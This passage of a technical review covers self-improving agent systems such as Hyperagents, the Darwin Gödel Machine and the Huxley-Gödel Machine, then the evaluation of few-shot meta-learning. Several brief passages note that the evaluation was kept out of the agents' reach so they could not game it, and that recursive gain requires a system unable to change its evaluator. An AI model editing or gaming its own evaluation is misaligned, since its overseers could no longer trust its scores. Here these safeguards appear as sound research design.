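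The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and it receives the locations of its code and earlier test results, along with the number of iterations left. Its one-line instruction is to modify any part of the code. The archive and the cycle of editing and testing work as in the DGM, but a child also inherits any changes to the meta agent and uses them when it makes its own edits.

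| Open to editing | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the meta agent's own | The language model |
| Tools | The tasks and their data |
| Memory and logs | The evaluation |
| Error handling and the order of operations | The choice of parent |
| The number and arrangement of model calls | The number of iterations and the time limit for each |

The researchers kept the items in the right-hand column fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming their evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They acknowledge that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if only its hardware. Hyperagents therefore still have the limit that started the regress, but they leave much less of the system fixed.

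In a side experiment, the agents could also edit how parents were chosen. Starting from random choice, they soon wrote rules resembling well-known search algorithms, which balance trying new options against relying on good ones. The average score on two kinds of task was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written formula. None of these differences was significant, but the results give no reason to expect that letting agents edit more of the system will automatically improve it.

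The two kinds of task were predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. In the robot task, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward and were then tested on writing them for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Each score in the table is the median of five runs on test tasks.

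| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting meta agent makes all the edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every alternative except the DGM with rewritten instructions. This suggests that an editable improvement procedure did about as well as one that a person had adapted to the tasks. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that already suited the DGM, hyperagents rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the tasks used for the search, while the DGM had reached 0.380.

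### Improvement@k and the transfer test

These scores measure task agents. To measure the improver itself, the researchers introduced improvement@k. For a meta agent M and a starting task agent A, it is

imp@k = test score of the best of up to k agents that M generates from A − test score of A.

M stays fixed throughout, so the result reflects its ability to improve task agents, not itself. The researchers choose the agent with the best score on validation questions and report its score on separate test questions, so a lucky test result can't affect the choice.

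They used the measure to test whether an improver developed on some tasks works on others. The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and none of the earlier runs had involved mathematics. An agent reads a problem, a reference solution, a marking guide and a candidate's solution, then gives one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

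From each of five earlier runs on paper decisions and robot rewards, the researchers transferred one hyperagent. They did not simply take the one with the highest score. Instead they calculated a growth score for each agent i from the scores α of its descendants:

G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ,

where d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.55, and a grandchild scores 0.70. The children contribute 0.060 and 0.030, and the grandchild contributes 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the growth score is 0.054. Distant descendants count for less because intermediate agents share the credit for them.

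The researchers also transferred each half of a hyperagent separately, either the task agent or the meta agent, and used the starting version of the other half. Each test ran for 50 iterations.

| Transferred | Lowest imp@50 in five runs | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.55 | 0.620 | 0.66 |
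| Both | 0.54 | 0.630 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the transferred meta agent. Agents transferred from the DGM with rewritten instructions had a median improvement of 0.0, so a good score on the earlier tasks was not enough for them to improve after transfer.

The edits suggest that the meta agents transferred because they had gained features that are useful for any task. Some had added code that reads earlier test results and summarises them for the next edit. Others kept a log of scores or a memory file. In one entry, generation 55 was described as the most accurate at judging papers but as rejecting too many, and the plan was to combine its strictness with the better balance of generation 64. Another addition checked whether the task agent gave nearly the same answer every time. In one case, the task agent accepted 99% of papers and was right on 49%, and after a correction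 it was right on 63%.

### How much of the head start is real

The difference between 0.630 and 0.0 overstates how much the graders improved at grading. The starting task agent scored 0.0 because the evaluation could not read grades that weren't in the required format. Choosing among the four grades at random would score 0.25 on average. Part of the improvement therefore came from producing readable answers, which is little evidence of mathematical skill. ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people wrote for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test questions without any search.

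The starting meta agent nevertheless failed to make this repair in most runs, even with 50 attempts. Its one-line instruction did not include advice to study the earlier results. A person could have added that advice in a sentence, so the comparison partly measures how little guidance the agent started with. It shows that the search can discover useful working habits, but not that those habits are better than the ones a competent engineer would build in from the start.

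Although there were only five runs, they are enough to show that the meta agents made a difference. The worst run with only a transferred meta agent improved by 0.55, while the best run without any transfer improved by 0.13. The runs may not have used equal computation, though, because an evolved agent can make more model calls in each of the 50 iterations than the starting agent, within the time limit.

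A longer experiment ran hyperagents on grading for 200 iterations and let the meta agent keep editing itself. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median score of 0.640, and those that began with the starting agent reached 0.610. On the 100-question test set, that is a difference of three questions, and it was not statistically significant. The significance test could easily miss a small real advantage, because with five pairs of runs its exact form can reach the usual threshold only if all five differences point the same way. Still, the transferred agents' large lead at 50 iterations had mostly disappeared by 200, so transfer sped up early improvement but did not clearly raise the final score.

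Starting from ProofAutoGrader removes the formatting problem. With a transferred meta agent and 200 iterations, the search raised the grader's score from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test questions, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes questions used in the search. The improved grader was mainly better at recognising solutions that deserved partial credit. These gains are much smaller than the 0.630, but they are better evidence of improved grading.

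### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The growth score reflects a problem that affects every system that replaces proof with testing. Wang and colleagues studied it directly for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as

CMP(a) = E[ the highest score in the clade of a at the end of the search ].

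An agent with a modest score can have a high CMP if its edits lead to good agents later, so CMP is closer than a benchmark score to the utility in Schmidhuber's proof condition. Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under assumptions that greatly simplify the original problem: only the final agent matters, tests can start afresh each time, proofs take no time, and every edit uses one unit of the budget. The real system can only estimate CMP, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but does not guarantee the results.

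The estimate is the number of tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed, divided by the number they have taken. Suppose every agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 3 and 2, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 6 and 7. The DGM would favour A for its higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B and its children have passed 17 of 30 tests and A and its children have passed only 11. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random value for each agent from a range centred near that agent's estimate, then edits the agent with the highest value. The range is wider when there are fewer results, so agents with little evidence still get a chance.

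To check the idea, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's guiding score in finished searches with the best result among its descendants. In the DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for about 8% and 15% of the variation in its descendants' best results. The correlations for the descendant-based estimate were 0.778 and 0.626.

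The comparison favours the new estimate, which uses results from some of an agent's descendants to predict the best result among the others. Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best result, so the estimate did not include the result it was predicting, but it still used information that the DGM's score lacks. For a newly created agent, which has no descendants, the estimate is no better than an ordinary score. The figures above also give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the gap narrows on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406) but widens on Polyglot. The weak correlation for present scores is the more reliable finding, and it undermines the DGM's assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at self-improvement.

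Better guidance had a smaller effect on the final agents. Both systems started at 40.0% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The gap on Polyglot was similar, with scores of 30.5% and 27.1% respectively. The difference in processor time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench and the DGM used 1,231, but the new system also runs edits and tests in parallel, so the estimate is not the only cause. In a larger search, the best agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on software issues not used in the search. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model scored 39.6%.

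### Learning from past revisions

A clade can also do well for reasons unrelated to its improvement procedure, such as starting with useful code or an easy problem. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the procedure from these other advantages. Its agents keep written instructions at two levels. Task-Skills describe how to do a task, such as finding an object in a house, and a Meta-Skill describes how to discover and revise Task-Skills.

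When the system proposes changing its Meta-Skill from m to m′, it goes back to the point in the search that prompted the change and restores everything as it was, including the library of Task-Skills. It then runs the search twice from this state x, once with each version:

Δ(x) = improvement with m′ from x − improvement with m from x.

It repeats the comparison from one other state and adopts m′ only if the average is positive. Either way, it records what it changed, how the search differed and what resulted. Later revisions can draw on these records.

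Feng and colleagues compared this test with the usual method of judging a revision by how well its branch of the search turned out. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the two methods gave opposite results for 15 of the 33 revisions where both had a clear result. In ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, the results were opposite for 18 of 24. This could happen if most branches improve regardless of the Meta-Skill, because a branch's success would then be weak evidence that the revision was good.

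The re-runs are also an imperfect standard, because they are short and the score differences are small. In one run that Feng and colleagues traced in detail, each search had two steps and scores moved in increments of 0.04. The first revision raised the score by 0.04 from one state and not at all from the other, and the system adopted it on that basis.

The records mattered more than the accept-or-reject decisions. With the language model Qwen3-32B, the full method solved 54.1% of ALFWorld's test tasks. When the system used re-runs only to accept or reject revisions, it solved 49.3%, the same as a competing system whose improvement procedure never changes. An earlier method that revises its Meta-Skill based on branch results solved 51.5%.

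Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Meta-Skill was useful by itself. They froze it, deleted the Task-Skills learned so far and started a new search on other ALFWorld tasks. This resembles the transfer test in *Hyperagents*, except that the new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones. The new Meta-Skill beat the earlier method's by 1.2 points with Qwen3-32B and by 0.6 points with a stronger model. These margins are too small to show that the Meta-Skill had become a better general improver.

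Self-improving systems differ in which parts they can change. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a system called Dream-RSI leaves its coding agent unchanged and improves the policy that decides what to explore, using simulations built from past searches. Hyperagents do almost the reverse. In the main experiments, the agent's code is editable, but the method for choosing a parent is fixed.

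### What self-acceleration would require

An agent can edit itself and get better at its tasks without its improvement procedure getting any better. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard called recursive gain. Each revised procedure must produce a better system than its predecessor did from the same starting point, with the same experience and budget. The advantage must hold across tasks, and the system must not be able to read, train on or change the evaluator. They found that few systems update their improvement procedure at all, and fewer show recursive gain.

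Self-acceleration requires the gains from one meta agent to the next to grow, whereas recursive gain only requires each meta agent to be better than the last. Suppose a meta agent M₀ produces M₁, which produces M₂, and so on, with the same budget at every step. To compare them, each meta agent gets the same starting task agent and the same number of attempts, and is scored by how much it improves the task agent's accuracy. Scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 would show recursive gain without acceleration, because the steps shrink from 0.20 to 0.05. Scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.28 would show acceleration over that range, because the steps grow from 0.02 to 0.11 as better meta agents make larger improvements to their successors. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a long series would need a measure without a ceiling, such as the computation each meta agent needs to reach a fixed level.

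The transfer test in *Hyperagents* compares two points, the starting meta agent and one from a later generation. This shows that the meta agent improved, but it takes at least three points to tell whether improvement is speeding up. The other evidence points towards slowing down. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which the paper suggests may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed. The habits that transferred also look like changes a system can make only once, such as starting to read its test results, which helps a meta agent a great deal. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

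The work on the other systems also does not show that later agents are better improvers than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues show only that some agents have better descendants than others. The matched re-runs of Feng and colleagues come closest, since they test an old and a new procedure from the same state. But each re-run compares only two neighbouring versions, and the starting state changes from one comparison to the next, so the results do not form a series.

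The missing experiment could use an existing system. *Hyperagents* released its agents and logs, so someone could take meta agents from successive generations of one run and measure improvement@50 for each. The test would need a task agent that already gives readable answers, a fixed amount of computation, and several kinds of task not used in the original run.

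## Held-out tasks and what few-shot image tests measured

The transfer test in *Hyperagents* gave the meta agents a new kind of task, whereas MAML's miniImageNet test changed only the classes. Researchers call both kinds of task "held-out" or "unseen". Much of the early evidence for fast adaptation came from few-shot image tests, and later experiments changed how people interpreted those scores.

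### What "unseen" can mean

The table orders test tasks roughly by how far they are from training.

| What is new | Example | Tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a known task | More photographs for a classifier that already sorts lions from buses | Ordinary machine-learning tests |
| A task from the same distribution | Another person's handwriting, after training on people from the same population | None of the three benchmarks below |
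| The classes, within a familiar dataset | Jellyfish, after training on other classes from the same photo collection | Omniglot, miniImageNet, part of Meta-Dataset |
| The dataset | Traffic signs, after training on photographs of animals and objects | The rest of Meta-Dataset |
| The kind of task | Working out the rules of a game, after learning to label pictures | None of the three benchmarks below |

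Omniglot contains 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. Its creators split it by alphabet, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) explains that in the hardest version of the test, a system must tell apart 20 characters from a single alphabet after seeing one example of each. Most published work uses an easier version that mixes characters from different alphabets. The usual split, which *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) describes, is also by character rather than by alphabet, with 1,200 characters for training and 423 for testing. A system can therefore train on some letters of an alphabet and be tested on the others. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed three years of work on their dataset. They saw notable progress on one-shot classification but noted that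 new splits and procedures had made the task easier. There was less progress on the other four Omniglot tasks, which include drawing new examples of a character.

Vinyals and colleagues found miniImageNet much harder than Omniglot. Most later work divides its 100 classes into 64 for training, 16 for choosing between versions of a model and 20 for testing. The classes are a random sample from ImageNet, so a test class can closely resemble a training class. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego note in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) that the dataset contains pairs as similar as house finch and robin, or meerkat and ferret. A larger ImageNet subset, tieredImageNet, reduces this overlap by grouping 608 classes into 34 categories and reserving whole categories for testing.

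*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combined ten image collections, including birds, aircraft, fungi, textures, sketches and traffic signs, to make tasks more varied and realistic. Three more were added later. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes two standard ways to use the benchmark. A system can train on some classes from eight of the collections, which leaves five wholly unseen, or on ImageNet alone, which leaves twelve. The number of classes and examples also varies from task to task. Every task still consists of sorting pictures into classes using labelled examples, so even Meta-Dataset does not test a new kind of task.

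### Rankings that change with the test

*Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) shows that miniImageNet's test tasks cannot strictly be new draws from the training distribution, though people often describe them that way. Suppose the training and test tasks came from one pool of classes. A thousand training tasks with five classes each would include 5,000 classes, counting repeats. If the pool were small, the training tasks would cover nearly all of it, and the test tasks would reuse the same classes. If the pool were very large, the training tasks would cover far more than 64 classes. Neither case produces 64 training classes and 20 completely different test classes. Much of the theory, including Baxter's bound, assumes a single distribution, so it does not directly apply to these benchmarks.

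Setlur and colleagues then built tests in which the distribution does stay the same. In one, each task was to learn a shopper's taste in shoes, defined as a pair of attributes from a list of 36. The learner had to separate shoes with both attributes from other shoes after seeing five examples of each. The researchers compared four methods. Prototypical networks compute features for each picture, average them within each class and assign a new picture to the class with the nearest average. Two other methods fit a linear classifier to the features, one using ridge regression and the other a support vector machine (SVM). The fourth was MAML without second derivatives.

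| Method | Shoes, 50 training tasks | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks | miniImageNet, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 77.7% | 86.6% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 74.8% | 85.6% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 74.1% | 85.1% | 77.7% |
| MAML, shortcut version | 69.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% |

The top three methods rank in the opposite order on miniImageNet. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the shift in distribution is responsible. When the shoe test used attributes that had not appeared in training, prototypical networks still came first and the SVM third.

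A cleaner experiment stayed within miniImageNet. The researchers found about 700 unused photographs for each of the 64 training classes and used them to test the same trained system on new pictures of old classes as well as on new classes. The rankings still changed. On the old classes, the four methods came in the same order as on the shoes. Two methods that rely on ordinary pretraining beat all four on the new classes but did not beat the best of them on the old ones. Always using the same labelled examples for each class during training had a similar effect, improving accuracy on new classes and reducing it on old ones. The method that does best on new classes may therefore not do best on more tasks like those in training, even though such tasks sound easier.

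Twenty test classes are also too few to distinguish systems with similar accuracy. Setlur and colleagues took two systems whose true accuracies on a pool of 120 classes differed by half a percentage point, then compared them on 100 random sets of 20 classes. The worse system scored higher in 15% of the comparisons. In another 25%, the better system led by more than twice the true difference. Adding more test tasks would not fix either error, because all the tasks reuse the same 20 classes. When the researchers instead tested on 160 classes from a pool of 552, the worse system never scored higher. Many published improvements on these benchmarks were no larger than 1.5 points.

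### Learning that leaves the features alone

MAML's scores seemed to show that a network could learn a new task in a few steps, whatever the test classes. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, examined what those steps change. They divided the network into a body, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a head, the last layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. The head has to change with every task because the labels are shuffled, so the open question was whether the body changes too.

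They trained a network with MAML in the usual way, then stopped the inner loop from changing the body during the test. On miniImageNet, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after normal adaptation using canonical correlation analysis, which matches patterns in two sets of features and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The layers of the body scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This difference was already present a third of the way through training.

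These results suggested removing most of the inner loop. In ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), the inner loop changes only the head, in both training and testing. NIL (No Inner Loop) starts with ANIL training, then discards the head and labels each new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples.

| Version | What changes on a new task | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples | Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example |
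|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All weights | 46.9% | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| ANIL | The last layer | 46.7% | 61.5% | 96.2% |
| NIL | No weights | 48.0% | 62.2% | 96.7% |

A system can do well without changing any weights. In a simplified case, suppose the body computes two features, roughly "has fur" and "has wheels". The picture labelled meerkat has the features (0.9, 0.1), and the one labelled tram has (0.1, 0.8). A new picture with the features (0.8, 0.2) is much closer to the meerkat, so the system labels it correctly. This is feature reuse, because all the system has learned about meerkats is where one of them lies among features it already had.

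ANIL also matched or beat MAML on three simple reinforcement-learning problems, such as making a simulated runner move in a given direction. Matching networks had shown a similar pattern earlier. Vinyals and colleagues let the whole set of labelled examples influence how the network encodes each picture, which made no difference on Omniglot and added about two percentage points on miniImageNet.

Feature reuse does not show that the outer loop is unnecessary, because the outer loop may be what produces the good features. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that it is. They compared features as in NIL, with one example per class, and measured accuracy of 48.4% for a network after MAML training, 39.7% for the same network trained as an ordinary classifier, and 32.9% for a network with random weights.

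### Ordinary pretraining catches up

Other researchers got much better results from ordinary pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, 2019) trained a network to classify all the training classes at once, froze the body and fitted a new last layer to the labelled examples of each test task. This baseline's training uses no episodes and does not reward learning from few examples.

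Earlier comparisons had underestimated pretrained networks. Chen and colleagues found that standard variations of the training pictures, such as random crops, flips and colour changes, raised a pretrained network's score on miniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5% with five examples per class. The pretrained network in the feature-reuse experiments had scored 54.4% in the same setting. Weak pretraining may explain part of that low score, though the two groups put different classifiers on top of their features.

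With a four-layer network, the baseline roughly matched MAML with five examples per class (62.5% against 62.7%) but trailed it with one (42.1% against 46.5%). A variant whose last layer compares only the directions of feature vectors reached 66.4% with five examples, about the same as the best meta-learner. With deeper networks, the plain baseline overtook some of the meta-learners on miniImageNet.

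The baseline did best when the test images differed more from the training images. Chen and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on miniImageNet and tested them on 50 species of birds from another dataset, with five examples per class. The baseline scored 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0%, matching networks 53.1% and MAML 51.3%. Much of MAML's deficit came from its short inner loop, which was long enough for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones. MAML normally takes a few steps on each new task, whereas the baseline trains its new layer for 100 iterations. MAML improved considerably when it also took 100 steps.

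Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, strengthened the case with better networks. They too trained one classifier on all the training classes, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to its features on each test task. On miniImageNet, this scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five, compared with 62.6% and 78.6% for MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner with the same type of network. The scores rose to 64.8% and 82.1% when they trained a second copy of their network to imitate the first one's graded outputs, which record, for instance, that a goat looks more like a horse than like an aeroplane.

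They also tested on Meta-Dataset, training only on ImageNet. Their plain version averaged 68.0% over ten datasets, compared with 60.9% for the best earlier results, picked separately for each dataset from seven methods and several network designs. The new baseline scored lower only on aircraft.

Tian and colleagues explain this success partly by how the benchmarks build their tasks. A lion belongs to the same class in every task, so the program can merge all the tasks into one problem with 64 classes. Distinguishing a robin from 63 other classes takes more detailed features than distinguishing it from four. When the researchers trained separate heads on a shared body instead of merging the classes, one-shot accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 58.5%. Merging is impossible when tasks require different outputs for the same input, as in the sine-wave problem, where ordinary pretraining failed and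 MAML succeeded.

For this reason, the image results do not settle whether meta-learning is useful in general. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that methods like MAML may still be preferable in areas such as reinforcement learning. Their results show that a system can score well on these benchmarks without being trained to learn quickly. It may not even need labels during pretraining. With a different network, features learned without labels scored 56.1% with one example per class, compared with 57.6% for features learned with labels. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, later found that researchers can choose the training method and the adaptation method completely independently. MAML is designed as if the two depend on each other, since its outer loop prepares the weights for one particular inner loop.

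### Tasks that require new features

Feature reuse works only if the existing features separate the new classes. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) argued in *BOIL* that this becomes less likely as the test data differ more from the training data. Their method, BOIL (Body Only update in Inner Loop), reverses ANIL by keeping the head fixed during a task and changing only the body in the inner loop. The fixed head assigns each class a direction in feature space, so the body has to move the features of each new class's pictures towards that class's direction. The outer loop still adjusts all the starting weights.

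The table gives accuracy with five classes and five examples of each, using a network of four convolutional layers.

| Training data | Test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Cars | Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| miniImageNet | Birds | 53.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Birds | Cars | 41.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |

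BOIL scores highest in every row, including those where training and test data come from the same collection. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the other methods, but report that it also scored highest when each method had settings that suited it. BOIL's lower and middle layers changed little, and most of the change took place in the upper layers of the body. The table does not show that BOIL beats ordinary pretraining. The 65.6% that Chen and colleagues reported for their baseline on birds came from a much deeper network, so the figures are not comparable.

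*Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result with a different method. Its outer loop learns which of a network's connections to keep and leaves their random starting weights unchanged. The inner loop then changes the features substantially on each task. The method beat MAML-based methods, sometimes by 15 percentage points or more, when the test came from a different dataset, but it often did worse with small networks on easy tasks.

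In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) kept MAML and changed the tasks, whereas BOIL and Meta-ticket changed the algorithm. Each task was to reproduce a function, generated by a small random network, from a few of its points. The researchers varied the early layers of these generating networks more than the last layer, so that a learner would need different features for different tasks. They measured how much MAML changed its features as 1 minus the similarity from canonical correlation analysis. This figure had been about 0.10 on miniImageNet. On the new tasks it exceeded 0.12 in all of the more than sixteen variants, and in one it averaged 0.36. They conclude that feature reuse depends heavily on the benchmark.

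The experiment supports that conclusion only in part. The new tests used a different type of network and predicted numbers instead of classes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The larger change in features may also not be useful, because models that had overfitted their training tasks showed it too. Increasing the inner steps from 1 to 32 changed the features little further and did not improve the results. A stronger test would freeze the network's body on these tasks, as in the original feature-reuse experiments, and measure how much accuracy depends on changing it.

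Still, the two sets of findings are consistent. MAML's outer objective does not depend on how the inner loop reaches a low loss. If one set of features works for all the training tasks, as is the case on miniImageNet and Omniglot, the outer loop can learn those features in advance and leave almost nothing for the inner loop to learn.

### Recent work on pretraining and in-context learning

In September 2026, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues re-examined how much few-shot scores depend on familiar data. They used eight datasets covering photographs, handwriting, music notation, ancient symbols and medical scans, and three older meta-learners (matching, prototypical and relation networks). They trained each network either on the labelled examples of the test task alone, or first on other classes from the same dataset (the standard set-up), or first on a different dataset.

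Pretraining on the same dataset added 33.4 percentage points on average over no pretraining, and pretraining on a different one added 23.8. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues regard the 9.7-point difference as an optimistic bias in the standard set-up, because someone with only five pictures of a rare disease is unlikely to have thousands of labelled pictures of similar diseases. The difference was only 2.0 points on miniImageNet, where the standard set-up added just 10, but it was much larger on specialised collections such as music notation.

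Averages over different pretraining sources hide a wide spread in scores. On Omniglot, with 20 classes and five examples of each, networks pretrained the standard way, on other Omniglot characters, scored 61.7%. Networks pretrained on other datasets scored between 45.5% and 72.6%. The best outside source beat the standard set-up, so image similarity is evidently not all that matters. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, and the average number of examples per class was among the better single predictors of a source's usefulness.

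The same experiments measured how much accuracy the networks gained from further training on the labelled examples of each test task. After pretraining on the same dataset, this further training added 1.4 points on average, but slightly lowered accuracy with one example per class. After pretraining on a different dataset, it added 7.7 points on average, rising from 3.8 with one example per class to 10.2 with ten. Learning during the test contributed more when the pictures were unfamiliar, which agrees with the results on birds and with BOIL. The experiments used small networks and pictures shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems.

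Many recent few-shot systems use in-context learning instead. This has made meta-learning and pretraining harder to compare, because such a system can use both. *PictSure* (2025) describes a transformer that takes labelled pictures and a new unlabelled one, and predicts the new one's label. The researchers kept the transformer's design fixed and changed the encoder, the pretrained network that turns pictures into features. The quality of the encoder's pretraining affected performance more than anything else they studied, even though the transformer had itself been trained to learn from examples.

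*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) helps explain mathematically what the outer loop can add in such a system. It compares a transformer with two ideal learners, one that has only the new task's examples and one that also has the representation shared by all the tasks. A transformer that has learned this representation from earlier tasks can need far fewer examples than the best learner without it. In this setting, learning to learn consists mostly of finding features that can be reused across tasks, so it largely overlaps with feature reuse.

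Researchers disagree about whether practising few-shot tasks produces a general ability. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) describes GEOM, a transformer trained on few-shot tasks from many small image datasets in different fields to favour generalisation over memorisation. According to *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026), models trained on one family of few-shot prompts do well on that family but generalise little beyond it, whereas in-context learning that emerges from general pretraining is much more likely to work on unseen tasks. This is plausible, but the two routes usually also differ in the amount and variety of data. A fair comparison would use the same data for both and change only whether the model practises few-shot tasks.

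Large-scale pretraining also makes it harder to keep test classes unseen. One encoder in the *PictSure* experiments was trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the collection from which miniImageNet takes its classes. miniImageNet's test classes are probably not new to a system that uses this encoder, so a high score would partly measure recognition of familiar objects. The medical scans also used in the experiments are a better choice, although other large pretraining sets may contain similar images.

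### How to read a high score

A high few-shot score is good evidence that a system can sort images into new classes from a handful of labelled examples when the images resemble those it trained on. For many applications, it doesn't matter whether this ability comes from good features or a good learning procedure. But the score alone does not show how much the system learned during the test, or whether reaching that score required an outer loop that rewards fast learning. NIL matched MAML's scores without changing any weights during the test, and the pretraining baselines matched them without training on few-shot tasks.

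The score would be more informative if reported with the accuracy of the same system when it cannot change its features and the accuracy of a well-trained ordinary classifier with a new last layer. The gain from adaptation should still be interpreted carefully, because a system that starts out less accurate has more room to improve. Networks that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues had pretrained on other kinds of image gained 17 percentage points on medical scans by training on ten labelled scans per class. The networks therefore learned during the test, but their task was still to sort images into classes, as in pretraining.

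## Whether learning speed on unseen tasks measures general adaptability

Accuracy gained during a test shows that a system learned something, and researchers often also measure how fast it learned unseen tasks as evidence of general adaptability. But a system may learn these tasks quickly only because its training happened to suit the test, and the ranking of two systems can depend on how the tester defines speed.

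### Measures of speed

The simplest measure of learning speed is the number of examples, gradient steps or actions a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The area under the learning curve is in effect the average performance over a whole run. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not using the best strategy from the start, which suits problems like the slot machines in RL², where every mistake reduces the expected total reward. Wall-clock time to a target also includes how long each step takes.

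Suppose learner A improves quickly and then stalls, while learner B starts slowly and overtakes it. The table gives their accuracy after each example, and neither improves after the eighth.

| Examples seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 50% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Learner B | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

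These two curves give opposite rankings under different measures and cut-offs.

| Measure | A | B | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for 60% | 2 | 4 | A |
| Examples needed for 80% | never | 6 | B |
| Average accuracy over 8 examples | 65.4% | 63.1% | A |
| Average accuracy over 12 examples | 66.9% | 72.1% | B |
| Time to 60%, if A takes 3 seconds per example and B takes 1 | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | B |

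Regret gives the same rankings as average accuracy here, because it adds up each learner's shortfalls from a fixed standard instead of its scores. A tester who picks the cut-off after seeing the learning curves can make either learner look faster.

Learning curves often cross in practice. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites a comparison in which they crossed in 15 of 36 cases, and adds that a crossing may appear only with a large amount of data. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of successive halving, a common method that gives every candidate a little data, drops the weaker ones and gives the rest more. The method almost always picked the best or second-best candidate when the candidates' curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

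Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, compared two runs of the optimiser Adam on the same image classifier. The runs ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%, but the run with the lower final error was behind for much of training, and the curves crossed several times even when they showed only the best error so far. Dahl and colleagues reject the area under the curve as a measure because it rewards early improvements that make no difference to most users. They prefer the time needed to reach a target close to the best known result, though they admit that any target is somewhat arbitrary.

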